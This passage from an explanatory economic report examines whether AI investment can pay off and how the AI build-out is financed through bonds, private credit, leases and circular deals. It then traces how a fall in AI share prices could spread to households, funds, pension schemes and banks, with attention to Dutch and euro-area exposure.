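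Price competition may also be less harmful than it looks. If the price of an AI service halves and customers then use three times as much of it, revenue rises by 50%. Profits rise too if the cost of each use falls about as fast as the price. This happened repeatedly with computer chips. But a larger market does not guarantee large profits for the companies that dominate it now.

### What revenue and output figures show so far

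Revenue is the optimists' best evidence, but it has not satisfied investors. On 23 July, Alphabet, which owns Google and one of the largest cloud businesses, reported much higher revenue but negative *free cash flow*, meaning that it spent more on its operations and investments than it took in. The seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value that day, as 冯 reported in Yicai. Investors were apparently not sure that the sales would pay for the construction.

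Carollo and colleagues found fast growth among AI developers, but they measured output, and a developer can double its sales while losing more money each year. Some of the sales may also be to customers that received money from AI companies. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026, a long time ago for companies growing this fast. The findings show that demand is rising quickly, but they give little indication of the profit margins that will remain once the market matures.

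Furman's November estimates of how much the data-centre build-out has helped the American economy look modest beside the rise in share prices. He used FRB/US, a Federal Reserve forecasting model, to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had followed its 2015–2022 trend. He estimated that the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The extra spending equalled 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumed that 75% of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad, so about one percentage point went to foreign producers.

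The rise in share prices roughly doubled the build-out's effect on the economy, because people who own shares feel richer and spend more. Together, the build-out and the rise in share prices raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If the build-out stopped and the gains on AI shares vanished, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, far too little to cause a recession.

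AI investment could still be profitable despite its small effect on GDP. Imported chips add almost nothing to American GDP when they arrive, but they can earn a lot for their owner. Conversely, spending on a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone ever pays to use the building. But the small effect is evidence against the idea that the share-price boom reflects an economy AI has already transformed.

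The mild outcome in a reversal also depends on the model, which is basically symmetric, so a fall in shares does about as much harm as an equal rise did good. The harm is usually greater in a financial crisis, because borrowers default and lenders cut back. Furman warned that this is just one model and questioned whether its prediction for a reversal was correct.

Productivity is a better test, because users will keep paying more for AI only if it saves them work or improves what they produce. The economists disagree somewhat about its effect on productivity. Furman told Yicai in July that American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. He guessed that AI had contributed about half a percentage point in total over that time. In November he still described the signs as "debatable and not large".

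Carollo and colleagues also found only small effects and attributed the recent pickup in productivity to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical. He found that *total factor productivity*, the part of growth that remains after accounting for additional workers and equipment, did not explain the gains in output per hour in 2024 and 2025. It had turned negative in 2026, which he took to mean that American companies were getting less out of the same people and machines.

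Mihov's measure, total factor productivity, is useful here because a data centre counts as equipment. Installing more computers can raise output per hour even when each computer contributes no more than before. But total factor productivity is hard to measure over a few quarters, and it can look worst when companies are paying to reorganise and have not yet seen the benefits. Furman expects this kind of delay, which economists call a J-curve because results dip before they rise. A dip alone cannot confirm that he is right, because a technology that never brings benefits would also begin with one.

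Furman guesses that AI so far adds about $170 billion a year to the American economy. That is less than a third of the $550 billion that five years of extra spending would need to earn, based on the earlier spending estimate. He also expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. If AI caused the whole increase, output after five years would be about 5% higher than without it. AI companies would then need to keep about a third of that gain as income to earn an ordinary return.

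A third would be a large share, because competition usually passes most of the benefit of a new technology on to customers and workers. But the companies also sell abroad, and they can take revenue from existing businesses, such as older software or advertising, without raising total output. On these rough numbers, the build-out could pay for itself if Furman's forecast is right and competition stays limited, but it would be hard to justify if productivity growth stays where it is.

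### Whether there is a bubble

Economists usually call share prices a bubble when they are higher than any reasonable profit forecast would support and investors hold the shares mainly because they expect to sell them for more. Shares can be expensive without being in a bubble if their price rests on an optimistic but reasonable forecast, though the price will still fall if that forecast turns out wrong.

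The evidence fits this second description better. Large companies have real and rising profits, their forward valuations fell during 2026, and customers are adopting AI quickly. But the leading companies' share prices require several more years of unusually fast growth, and the productivity figures do not yet show where all the money would come from. The ECB takes a similar position. It says in its November review that disappointing news about how fast and in what form companies adopt AI could lower earnings expectations and affect other assets and countries, a concern that applies whether or not the market is a bubble.

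Even a modest slowdown in earnings growth could hurt share prices. Analysts expect S&P 500 earnings to grow by 16.3% in 2027, about twice the long-term average, according to MarketWatch. If they grew by only 8%, earnings would be 7% lower than expected. If investors then also paid 15 times expected earnings, down from 17.7, prices would be about 21% lower than if earnings had met expectations and the multiple had stayed the same, even though companies would still be earning more than the year before. Worries of this kind had already brought the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, close to a correction by the end of October.

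### Large share offerings and index funds

The ECB warned in its November review that a wave of large *initial public offerings* (IPOs), in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time, could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). Founders and early investors know their company better than the public does, and they prefer to sell when prices are high. If many of them sell at about the same time, they may think prices will not rise much further. The sign is unreliable, because companies also go public when they need capital or when early backers want their money back after a long wait.

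*Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026), a special feature in the review, considers large offerings together with passive investing, in which a fund copies an index instead of picking shares. An index fund holds shares in every company in its index, usually in proportion to the market value of the shares available for trading. When a company joins the index, the fund has to buy its shares at whatever price they have reached.

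Suppose an AI developer sells 500 million new shares at $100 each in its IPO, bringing its total to 10 billion shares. The offering raises $50 billion and values the whole company at $1 trillion, although the public can trade only 5% of its shares.

If index funds own a fifth of the tradable shares of each company in an index, they will have to buy $10 billion of the developer's shares when it joins. Early investors and employees usually have to wait some months after an IPO before they can sell. If half the company's shares eventually became tradable, the funds would need to own $100 billion worth at the same share price. Unless savers put new money into the funds, the funds would have to sell shares in other companies to pay for these purchases.

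Index funds' purchases can push up the price of a company joining the index when few of its shares are available, regardless of its expected profits. They also increase the proportion of ordinary savings that depends on AI. But the upward pressure on the price is temporary. Once a fund owns the right number of shares, it doesn't have to trade when their price changes, because the value of its holding moves in line with the index. Other investors know the index rules and can buy in advance, which spreads the effect over a longer period.

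In the constant-growth formula, if investors require a return of 8% and expect growth of 5%, raising expected growth to 6% raises the price by half. Small changes in investors' long-term forecasts can therefore cause large swings in the price of a newly listed AI company, and a fund that must buy on a set day may pay far more than it would have a few weeks earlier or later.

If investors value the developer in the example at $1 trillion and want a return of 8% a year, it will have to be worth about $1.5 trillion after five years without payouts. If the market then values it at 25 times earnings, it will have to earn about $59 billion a year. At 17.7 times earnings, the ratio for the S&P 500 in early November, it would have to earn about $83 billion.

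Large offerings can also make the financial system safer. A company doesn't have to repay money it raises by selling new shares, so if the business disappoints, shareholders take the loss rather than lenders. Listed companies must also publish regular accounts of what they earn and spend. Such accounts from AI developers would make it easier to judge the underlying demand for AI.

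## How the AI build-out is financed

Technology companies paid for the early AI build-out mainly with cash from their existing businesses. Their planned spending now exceeds that cash, so they also rely on bonds, private loans, long leases and investments in one another. The form of financing largely determines who loses money if AI earns less than expected.

### When cash flow stops covering the spending

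Hyperscalers will need more than $1 trillion for capital spending by 2028, equal to about 3% of current annual American output, according to *Big tech, big debt*, a post on the ECB's blog by Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026). That figure is at the low end of credit analysts' estimates.

Once a company has used up its spare cash, its borrowing can grow much faster than its construction. Suppose its operations bring in $150 billion a year. If it spends $120 billion on data centres, it has $30 billion left to save or pay out to shareholders. If it spends $180 billion, it needs $30 billion from outside. Increasing that spending by a sixth, to $210 billion, doubles the outside money it needs to $60 billion.

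The hyperscalers seem to have reached this point in about 2026. In January, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, wrote in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that they expected the shift. According to Yicai, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) wrote in its November *Financial Stability Report* that strong cash flow had limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow at least until this year. The IMF says the hyperscalers' free cash flow is now falling fast.

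The shortfall may be temporary. S&P Global, a credit rating agency, expects the hyperscalers' cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. It warned that their credit ratings could suffer if cash flow doesn't recover. Companies can also reduce the shortfall by building less, but only where they haven't already signed contracts for chips and data centres.

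### Corporate bonds

The simplest way for a hyperscaler to borrow is to sell bonds to pension funds, insurers and investment funds. In a 15 October article, Georgieva wrote that large technology companies financing AI infrastructure now account for about 10% of *investment-grade* bond issuance, up from less than 1% two years earlier, according to IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026). Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider relatively unlikely to default.

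The Fed reported a much higher share, with borrowing for advanced computing growing from less than 6% of investment-grade issuance by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. The two figures are compatible because the Fed counts more kinds of borrowers and compares them with a smaller market, which excludes bonds issued by banks and other financial firms. Georgieva's figure refers to investment-grade bonds worldwide, according to Stan.

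Georgieva's figure rose tenfold partly because the hyperscalers used to borrow very little, but the dollar amounts are also large. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Yicai's account of the Fed report. This total includes more than ordinary corporate bonds. The hyperscalers' own bond sales exceeded $100 billion in 2025, more than three times their average for the previous five years, according to IESE, a Spanish business school.

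A hyperscaler might sell $10 billion of bonds to build a data centre. Such bonds are usually unsecured, so their holders have a claim on the company as a whole rather than on a particular building or machine. If the data centre earns nothing, the company still owes the $10 billion and can pay it from its advertising or software revenue. Its shareholders bear the loss, and the bondholders go unpaid only if the whole company runs out of money.

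Bondholders can lose money without a default if yields rise and they have to sell before maturity. Hyperscalers borrow for considerably longer than companies in other industries, so their bond prices fall more when yields rise.

### Bonds sold in euros

After borrowing heavily in dollars, the hyperscalers turned to other currencies, starting with the euro. Companies, including large European ones, borrow abroad to reach more investors, lower their costs or match their spending in a foreign currency. Duquerroy and colleagues found that the five hyperscalers had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August 2026. That was close to 10% of all their bonds, which implies a total of roughly €400 billion.

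The €40 billion is only slightly more than 1% of the main indices of euro corporate bonds. But the hyperscalers accounted for just under 10% of new euro bonds from non-financial companies. Amazon and Alphabet were the two largest issuers in that market in 2026, and one of Amazon's bond sales was the market's largest to date. The hyperscalers also accounted for 15% of the growth in euro-area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026. Pension funds and insurers bought many of the hyperscalers' bonds because they wanted safe bonds with long maturities.

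Demand for hyperscalers' bonds was strong until the middle of the year. Their *cover ratio*, which is investors' orders for a new bond divided by the amount on sale, then began to fall, while it stayed high for euro-area companies. Investors also began to demand a larger *credit spread*, the extra yield for the risk of lending to a company. Spreads on hyperscalers' bonds rose when the companies announced more spending or borrowing, while other companies' spreads stayed stable. Duquerroy and colleagues interpret the weaker demand as a return to normal, as investors adjusted to the prospect of many more long-term bonds.

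Hyperscalers' bond sales could make borrowing more expensive for other companies. Investors who expect more bonds soon may hold out for higher yields. An insurer with a limit on its corporate bond holdings may have to sell some to make room for a large new issue. Funds that track a bond index have to buy more hyperscaler debt as its weight in the index grows. So far these effects have been small. Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as hyperscalers, but they could still borrow easily.

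Lagarde relied on this analysis when she described the effects as small and temporary in her letter of 6 November, so the letter isn't separate evidence. The data end in August and cover only the first wave of sales by companies with excellent credit. Lagarde expects a broader range of AI firms to borrow in the coming years, and some of them will probably be weaker.

The sales also bring Europe some benefits. Investors can buy bonds with longer maturities and higher ratings than most euro-area companies offer, and they gain exposure to an industry that has little presence in European indices. The market has also proved able to absorb very large deals, which may help European companies that need to raise a lot of money.

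### Private credit and loans against chips

Many smaller AI companies cannot borrow as cheaply as Amazon or Alphabet. They include *neoclouds*, which mainly rent out computing power for AI. According to the IMF, neoclouds have more debt and lower profits than the hyperscalers, which makes them potential weak links.

Such companies often turn to *private credit*, loans that come from funds and other non-banks and are not traded on public markets. A fund can agree terms directly with a borrower and may accept unusual collateral, such as computer chips or a customer's promise to pay for computing power. In return, it usually charges more than bond investors would. Lagarde wrote that private credit and private equity had played a key role in financing the development of large language models and that private markets were becoming a significant source of debt for AI infrastructure.

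A loan secured by chips is riskier the faster the chips lose value. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips and borrows $8 billion of the price from a private credit fund, agreeing to repay $1.6 billion a year, plus interest, for five years. If it fails after two years, it still owes $4.8 billion. If the chips have lost a fifth of their original price each year, they are worth $6 billion, and the fund can recover its money by selling them. If better chips or weak demand have reduced their value by 40% a year, they are worth only $3.6 billion, and the fund loses $1.2 billion, which it passes on to its investors.

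The Fed found that chipmakers often reduce this risk for the lender by guaranteeing a minimum resale value. If the chipmaker in this example had guaranteed a value of $5 billion after two years, it would have to cover the $1.4 billion shortfall, and the fund would get all its money back. The guarantee helps the neocloud borrow and the chipmaker sell more chips, but it also leaves the chipmaker with a risk that doesn't appear among its debts.

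The guarantee is most dangerous if the chips lose value because demand for AI is weak, since the chipmaker's new sales would then fall too. If they lose value because the chipmaker has released a much better chip, it can pay some of what it owes under the guarantee with the profit on the new chips. A better chip from a rival would lower the value of the guaranteed chips and also reduce the chipmaker's new sales.

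In May, the ECB warned that private credit could cause larger losses for euro-area financial institutions if AI earned less than expected, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt for advanced computing was outstanding in October. Private loans add to that, and nobody has a reliable total, so the size of the risk is hard to judge.

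The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private-credit vehicles and other firms involved in this financing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). A loan from a private fund may therefore be partly funded by banks.

### Leases and separate companies

A hyperscaler can also use a data centre without borrowing to build it, by signing a long contract to rent it from a company that builds and owns it. The owner then uses the promised rent as security to borrow from "banks, bond investors or private credit funds", in the ECB's words. The owner is often a *special-purpose company*, set up only to hold that project. Its lenders can normally claim the building, the equipment and the rent, but not the other assets of the investors who set it up.

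Suppose a special-purpose company builds a $10 billion data centre with $1 billion from its owners and a $9 billion loan at 6.5% interest. It repays the loan in equal yearly instalments of about $0.96 billion over 15 years. A hyperscaler agrees to rent the centre for $1.2 billion a year, which covers the instalments and leaves $0.24 billion for the owners and any costs they have to bear.

If the hyperscaler has signed for all 15 years and demand for AI disappoints, it must keep paying for a building it barely needs. Its shareholders bear the loss, and the lenders are repaid. But if the hyperscaler has signed for only five years and then leaves, the special-purpose company still owes about $6.9 billion. If the building and its ageing equipment are worth $4 billion by then, the company's owners lose their whole stake and the lenders lose $2.9 billion.

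The length of the lease therefore matters as much as the tenant's credit. A hyperscaler can make lenders more willing to accept a short lease by offering a *residual value guarantee*, a promise to cover part of the shortfall if it leaves early. Chipmakers give similar guarantees.

Meta used a separate company to finance its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the joint venture, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The project's bonds carried an A+ rating, the fifth-highest grade, and yielded 6.58%.

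Long leases to rich companies give pension funds and insurers the steady income they want over many years, while short leases let hyperscalers leave if their needs change. But an investor who looks only at a hyperscaler's reported debt will miss much of what it has promised to pay.

One reason is that, under American accounting rules, a company records a lease on its balance sheet only when it can start using the building or equipment. If it signs a 15-year lease in 2026 for a data centre that opens in 2028, the obligation won't appear among its liabilities until 2028. The ECB wrote that such commitments are "debt-like in economic terms". As the data centres open, reported debts will rise even if the companies sign no new contracts. The ECB expects that leverage and credit ratings would worsen if earnings disappointed at the same time.

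### How much the companies have promised to pay

The ECB estimated that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, well above their recorded liabilities. The eight were Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, and the AI developer Anthropic. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. The two estimates use different methods and cover different groups of companies, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in commitments.

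The Fed's figure includes leases that have not started, residual value guarantees and *take-or-pay* contracts, in which a buyer must pay for an agreed amount even if it doesn't use it. EconoTimes, citing the Fed's report, put the recorded debt of seven large technology companies at just over $800 billion. If the Fed's figure covers the same seven companies, their off-balance-sheet commitments are almost four times their recorded debt. Fed governor Michael Barr said the commitments had also grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

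A commitment differs somewhat from a debt of equal size. A promise to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years adds up to $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% it is worth about $9.7 billion today. A guarantee may never require any payment. The company can also use the data centre it pays for or resell the capacity.

The total may also include some capacity more than once. If a developer promises to rent computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company has promised to lease the data centre that provides it, the total includes both promises. The lease still carries risk, because the cloud company owes the rent even if the developer fails to pay.

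Rating agencies take these obligations into account. S&P has started to add the ones that behave like debt to the hyperscalers' recorded debt, which makes the companies look less safe than their balance sheets suggest. But the assumptions behind credit ratings may prove wrong. Duquerroy and colleagues note that agencies have to guess how fast revenue and debt will grow in a new industry.

### How circular financing works

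As an example of circular financing, suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid anything.

The chipmaker's $10 billion investment comes back as payment for chips, so its only cash cost is making them. If that cost is $4 billion, it reports a $6 billion profit. In effect, it has traded the chips for a share of the developer, so the profit depends on what that share is worth. If the developer later fails, the chipmaker has to write off the $10 billion stake, which cancels the earlier profit and leaves a loss of the $4 billion it spent on production.

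The deal can still turn out well. If the developer uses the chips to sell outside customers $15 billion of services, the chipmaker has financed a good customer early. If those customers pay only $3 billion, the original sale overstated demand. Investors cannot tell the two cases apart when the chipmaker reports its sales, because the developer doesn't have those customers yet.

Cloud companies make similar deals, investing in AI developers that then rent computing power from them. According to the ECB, circular deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". A cloud company that expects more revenue may order more chips. If the developer's demand depends on further investment from its suppliers, companies throughout the chain can build too much.

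The stakes can also raise reported profits without any sale. If a cloud company owns 10% of a developer and new investors raise the developer's valuation from $100 billion to $200 billion, the stake's value rises from $10 billion to $20 billion. The cloud company can report the $10 billion increase as a gain, though it has received no cash. The ECB noted that Alphabet and Amazon report income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. If a developer's value fell, such gains could reverse while the cloud company's sales to it were weakening.

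### What the IMF's $1.4 trillion counts

The IMF studied 14 publicly disclosed deals since 2023 in which investors led by the hyperscalers put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI firms, alongside $650 billion of debt. In exchange, the investors obtained commitments for $1.4 trillion of future revenue, as Vamvakidis and Wu explain. The $1.4 trillion is the value of promised purchases, such as orders for chips and cloud services, not the amount anyone has invested or stands to lose.

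The money put into the deals totals $950 billion, about two thirds of it debt. Georgieva used a similar figure in November, just over $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes, but hers was for the sales expected in return. Press reports sometimes describe both figures as the size of circular financing.

Even if the AI firms spent the full $950 billion on their promised purchases, they would still need another $450 billion, plus money to pay their staff and lenders. Much of the money must eventually come from customers, or else from new investors.

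The ratios in the IMF's sample help to explain the "triple whammy" that Wu described. For every $10 billion of equity, the deals contain about $22 billion of debt and $47 billion of promised purchases. If a developer with these amounts lost many of its customers and could afford only half of its promised purchases, its suppliers would lose more than $23 billion of expected sales. Its equity might fall to $3 billion, and its lenders could no longer count on getting back their $22 billion.

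A supplier that has also invested in the developer and lent it money would suffer all of these losses at once, while an ordinary supplier would suffer only the first. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" because the investments lose value at the same time as the revenue expected from them falls.

Stan reported that the firms that received the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, so other parties to the deals must owe the remaining $330 billion or so. A few of the receiving firms account for most of the financing and the promised revenue. This makes the arrangement easier to monitor than one with thousands of borrowers, but one firm's failure could hurt several suppliers and lenders.

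The sample is an imperfect measure of risk. It includes only deals that companies disclosed, so the true total could be larger. However, some commitments may stretch over many years or allow the buyer to reduce its orders. A supplier that releases a customer from half of its orders loses expected sales, but it may avoid the cost of making the chips or building the data centre if it hasn't started.

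### Supplier finance and strong borrowers

Lending to customers is an old and common practice. Car makers have finance companies that lend to buyers, and makers of aircraft and machinery often help their customers borrow. A supplier may understand the product and its resale value better than a bank, and it may accept more risk because it also profits from the sale.

Car makers also lend to their customers, but AI suppliers that do so face more concentrated risks. A car maker lends to many thousands of people, whose wages mostly do not depend on the car industry, and it can resell the car if one of them defaults. AI suppliers depend on a few large customers whose income comes from the AI industry. If one of those customers fails because demand for AI is weak, the resale price of its chips will probably fall too. Suppliers that take shares in their customers also have no right to repayment.

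The largest borrowers have strong balance sheets. The hyperscalers often have credit ratings of AA- or higher, while most euro-area corporate borrowers are rated between A and BBB. They also make large profits from other businesses and could cut spending on new projects if revenue disappointed. In January, the BIS economists judged that the AI boom's risks to financial stability "appear moderate", although they thought the boom's survival depended on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations. In April, the IMF considered what would happen if AI investment slowed significantly and the firms that relied on circular financing lost value. It judged that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently".

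Both judgments predate much of the borrowing in 2026 and the IMF's October warning. The hyperscalers' own bonds still look fairly safe, because a company such as Alphabet could pay its bondholders even if many of its data centres lost money. A hyperscaler's ability to pay also protects the lenders to a special-purpose company if the hyperscaler has signed a lease for the full length of the loan.

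It does much less for lenders to a neocloud whose chips are losing value, or to a data centre whose tenant can leave after five years. Repayment then depends on demand for AI, unless a stronger company has promised to cover the loss. S&P found that investment-grade companies often guarantee the obligations of firms with low or no credit ratings. Barr warned that increasingly complex financing could make it harder for investors to see who would bear the losses. A guarantee protects the lender if the borrower can't repay, but it exposes the hyperscaler or chipmaker that gave it to losses that its recorded debt doesn't reflect.

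## How a fall in AI shares would spread

A fall in AI share prices would first hurt the people and institutions that own the shares. It could then hurt others because shareholders spend less, companies build less, investors sell unrelated assets to raise cash, and borrowers fail to repay. Spending and building would probably weaken over months, while forced sales can begin within a day.

### Household spending and company investment

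Economists commonly estimate that households cut yearly spending by a few cents for each euro of wealth they lose. DNB's *Beleggingen huishoudens groeien door naar € 240 miljard* (2026) reports that Dutch households' investments reached a record €241.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers all their investments, not only AI shares. If these investments lost 20% of their value, households would be about €48 billion poorer. At three cents per euro, they would spend about €1.5 billion less a year, or roughly 0.1% of Dutch GDP.

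The effect would be larger in the United States, where households keep more of their savings in shares. In the Netherlands, many people own shares mainly through a pension fund and may not notice a loss for some time. But a recent reform ties Dutch pensions more closely to investment results, so losses will reach savers sooner.

Lower share prices also make it more expensive for companies to raise money. A developer worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling 5% of itself. If its value drops to $600 billion, it has to sell more than 8% to raise the same amount, and its existing owners may prefer to postpone building a data centre. Hyperscalers can keep building with profits from their other businesses, but their shareholders may press them to spend less.

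Foreign companies would bear much of the loss of income. If three quarters of the extra American spending on data centres goes to foreign producers, as Furman assumed, they receive about $330 billion of the $440 billion a year. Asian chip factories would lose orders, and so might ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips. Dutch workers could therefore lose their jobs in an American investment slump even if no Dutch investor owned American shares.

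### Withdrawals from funds

Many investment funds let investors take their money out within days, although the funds' assets may take weeks to sell at a fair price. Suppose a corporate bond fund has €5 million in cash and €95 million in bonds, and its investors ask for €15 million. The fund pays out its cash and has to sell bonds to raise the other €10 million. If it can only sell them quickly at 4% below their recorded value, it has to sell bonds recorded at about €10.4 million. The investors who stay bear the €0.4 million loss, so anyone who expects others to leave has a reason to leave first.

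Fund managers often sell whatever is easiest to sell. A fund that has lost money on AI shares might therefore sell safe bonds or shares in a food company, spreading the fall to assets unrelated to AI.

Investors withdrew money from funds after war broke out in the Middle East at the end of February 2026. Withdrawals were particularly large at funds holding high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026). Insurers, pension funds and investment funds also reduced their holdings of shares and riskier bonds, but non-banks got through this period without significant disruption.

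This is encouraging, but an AI slump would be a harder test. In this episode, share and corporate bond prices mostly recovered, helped by strong earnings reports from American companies. If disappointing AI earnings caused the next fall, company earnings might not support a recovery.

Private credit funds had more trouble. In early 2026, investors in American funds that had lent heavily to software and AI companies often asked to withdraw more than the funds' *redemption gates* allowed. A gate limits how much investors can withdraw in a given period. If a $10 billion fund allows withdrawals of 5% a quarter and investors ask for $1.2 billion, it pays out $500 million and investors must wait for the remaining $700 million.

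A limit on withdrawals, known as a gate, lets a fund avoid selling loans at a bad price, but investors who need cash must then find it elsewhere. Investors in similar funds may also rush to withdraw before their own fund reaches its limit.

### Borrowing, margin calls and forced sales

Forced selling is most severe when investors have borrowed. Suppose a fund holds €300 million of AI shares and has borrowed €200 million to buy them. Its capital is €100 million, so its leverage is three times. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth €270 million, but the fund still owes €200 million. Its capital falls to €70 million, and its leverage rises to almost 3.9 times.

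If the lender insists on leverage of no more than three times, the fund can hold only €210 million of shares. It has to sell €60 million, twice what it lost, and use the money to pay its debt down to €140 million. In general, a fund that wants to restore its original leverage must sell

S = A × x × (L − 1)

Here S is the value it must sell, A is the value of its assets before the fall, x is the percentage fall in prices and L is its leverage. A fund with no debt has leverage of one and doesn't have to sell anything. A €300 million fund with leverage of two would have to sell €30 million after the same 10% fall, and one with leverage of five would have to sell €120 million.

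Whether such sales set off a spiral depends on how much of the market these funds own and how readily others buy. Suppose funds with leverage of three own 5% of the market, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 2%. After a 10% fall, the funds sell a fifth of their original holdings, or 1% of the market, and prices drop by another 2%. That causes another round of sales, about a fifth as large as the first. Later rounds are smaller still, and prices fall by roughly 12.5% in total.

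If the same funds owned 10% of the market, the total fall would be about 17%. If they owned 25%, each round would be about as large as the one before, and prices would keep falling until other investors decided the shares were cheap enough to buy.

The IMF thinks borrowing could start a fall in AI shares as well as deepen it. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes its warning that "growing leverage could be a catalyst" for a correction, because hyperscalers are borrowing more and investors have been using leverage to buy AI shares. The headline is stronger than the IMF's warning, which is conditional.

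Investors can also take on leverage through *derivatives*, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Suppose an investor buys futures, a type of derivative, on €100 million of shares and deposits €8 million as *margin*, or collateral. If the shares fall by 5%, the investor owes €5 million in cash, usually by the next day. The clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, may also raise the required deposit to €12 million because prices are swinging more widely. The investor then needs €9 million at once and may have to sell other assets to raise it.

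Such *margin calls* could be a problem even for pension funds that own their shares outright. DNB noted in the autumn of 2025 that many Dutch pension funds had increased their interest rate hedges before moving to the new pension system. These hedges typically gain value when interest rates fall and lose it when rates rise. If AI shares fell because the economy was weakening, rates would probably fall too, and the hedges would bring in cash. But if they fell because bond yields had jumped, a fund would lose money on its shares and face margin calls on its hedges at the same time.

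Pension funds can also slow a market fall. Their members can't withdraw savings whenever they like, and many funds try to keep a fixed proportion of their assets in shares. Suppose a fund has €40 billion in shares and €60 billion in bonds. If its shares fall by 20% and its bonds don't change, it has to buy almost €5 billion of shares to return to 40%. Purchases like this give indebted funds someone to sell to, unless the pension funds need the cash for margin calls.

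### Losses on bonds and private loans

A fall in a company's shares can make lenders doubt its profits and demand a higher yield, which lowers the price of its existing bonds.

Euro-area investors are directly exposed through the AI bonds that companies have issued in euros, according to Xinhua's summary of the ECB's November review. If yields on the hyperscalers' roughly €40 billion of euro bonds rose by one percentage point and prices fell by 8%, as a typical ten-year bond's would, holders would lose about €3.2 billion. The euro area could easily absorb that. The loss would be much larger if investors became wary of corporate debt in general, because hyperscalers' bonds are only a small part of the euro corporate bond market. The ECB noted in May that investors around the world were accepting very little extra yield for corporate risk, so yields could rise a lot if investors became more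 cautious.

Losses on private loans take longer to appear. Nobody trades the loans daily, so a fund estimates their value and may keep a struggling borrower's loan at full value for months. When the borrower misses a payment, the recorded value can drop from €100 to €70 in one step. An investor who relied on the earlier figure may then unexpectedly need cash.

The largest Dutch insurers had more than €16 billion in private credit in 2025, about 8% of the assets they manage, according to DNB's *Financial Stability Report* of spring 2026. The amount had grown by around a third in four years, and the quality of the loans was often unclear, as DNB's *Heightened risk of cyber attacks and market corrections due to geopolitical unrest* reported. The €16 billion includes loans of all kinds, but if a quarter of it had gone to AI and software companies and the insurers lost a fifth of that, the loss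 would be about €0.8 billion, or 0.4% of their assets.

Private credit is still a small market in the euro area, and the ECB expected direct losses from trouble in the American market to be limited. It was more concerned that investors might turn against private credit everywhere, regardless of which borrowers a particular European fund had lent to. High-yield bonds could also suffer, because they appeal to some of the same investors.

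### Banks' links with non-banks

Banks lend to investment funds and other non-banks, so they could lose money if these firms fail. But a bank usually has considerable protection. Suppose a private credit fund lends €100 million to AI companies, using €70 million from its investors and €30 million from a bank. The investors bear the first €70 million of losses, so the bank loses money on its loan to the fund only if the fund's loans lose more than 70% of their value. The bank could lose more if it had also lent directly to the same companies.

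European banks lend only limited amounts to private credit funds, according to DNB. The risk is greater in the United States, where the largest banks have close to $1 trillion of AI-related exposure.

Euro-area banks also depend on non-banks for funding. The ECB pointed out in May that, taken together, these banks owe non-banks more than non-banks owe them. Suppose a bank has lent €4 billion to investment funds, and the funds keep €10 billion in deposits at the bank. If losses on AI shares leave the funds short of cash, they might withdraw €3 billion. The bank would then have to find that money quickly, even though it has lost nothing on its loans.

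A healthy bank can usually find the money in its cash reserves or borrow it from the central bank against good collateral. A bank that other lenders already distrust would find this harder. It might stop lending to businesses to save cash, so trouble at investment funds could make it harder for a bakery or a builder to get a loan.

### What Dutch and euro-area investors hold

DNB put Dutch exposure to AI investment at €13.5 billion, but Gore-Langton did not say which investors or assets it had counted. He mentioned the figure when discussing global investment in AI infrastructure, so it may cover money tied to data centres and similar projects. He also compared it with global AI investment in 2026, which the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated at about $1 trillion. The €13.5 billion is less than 2% of that, but this percentage is a weak measure of risk if one figure is the value of existing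 holdings and the other is a year's spending.

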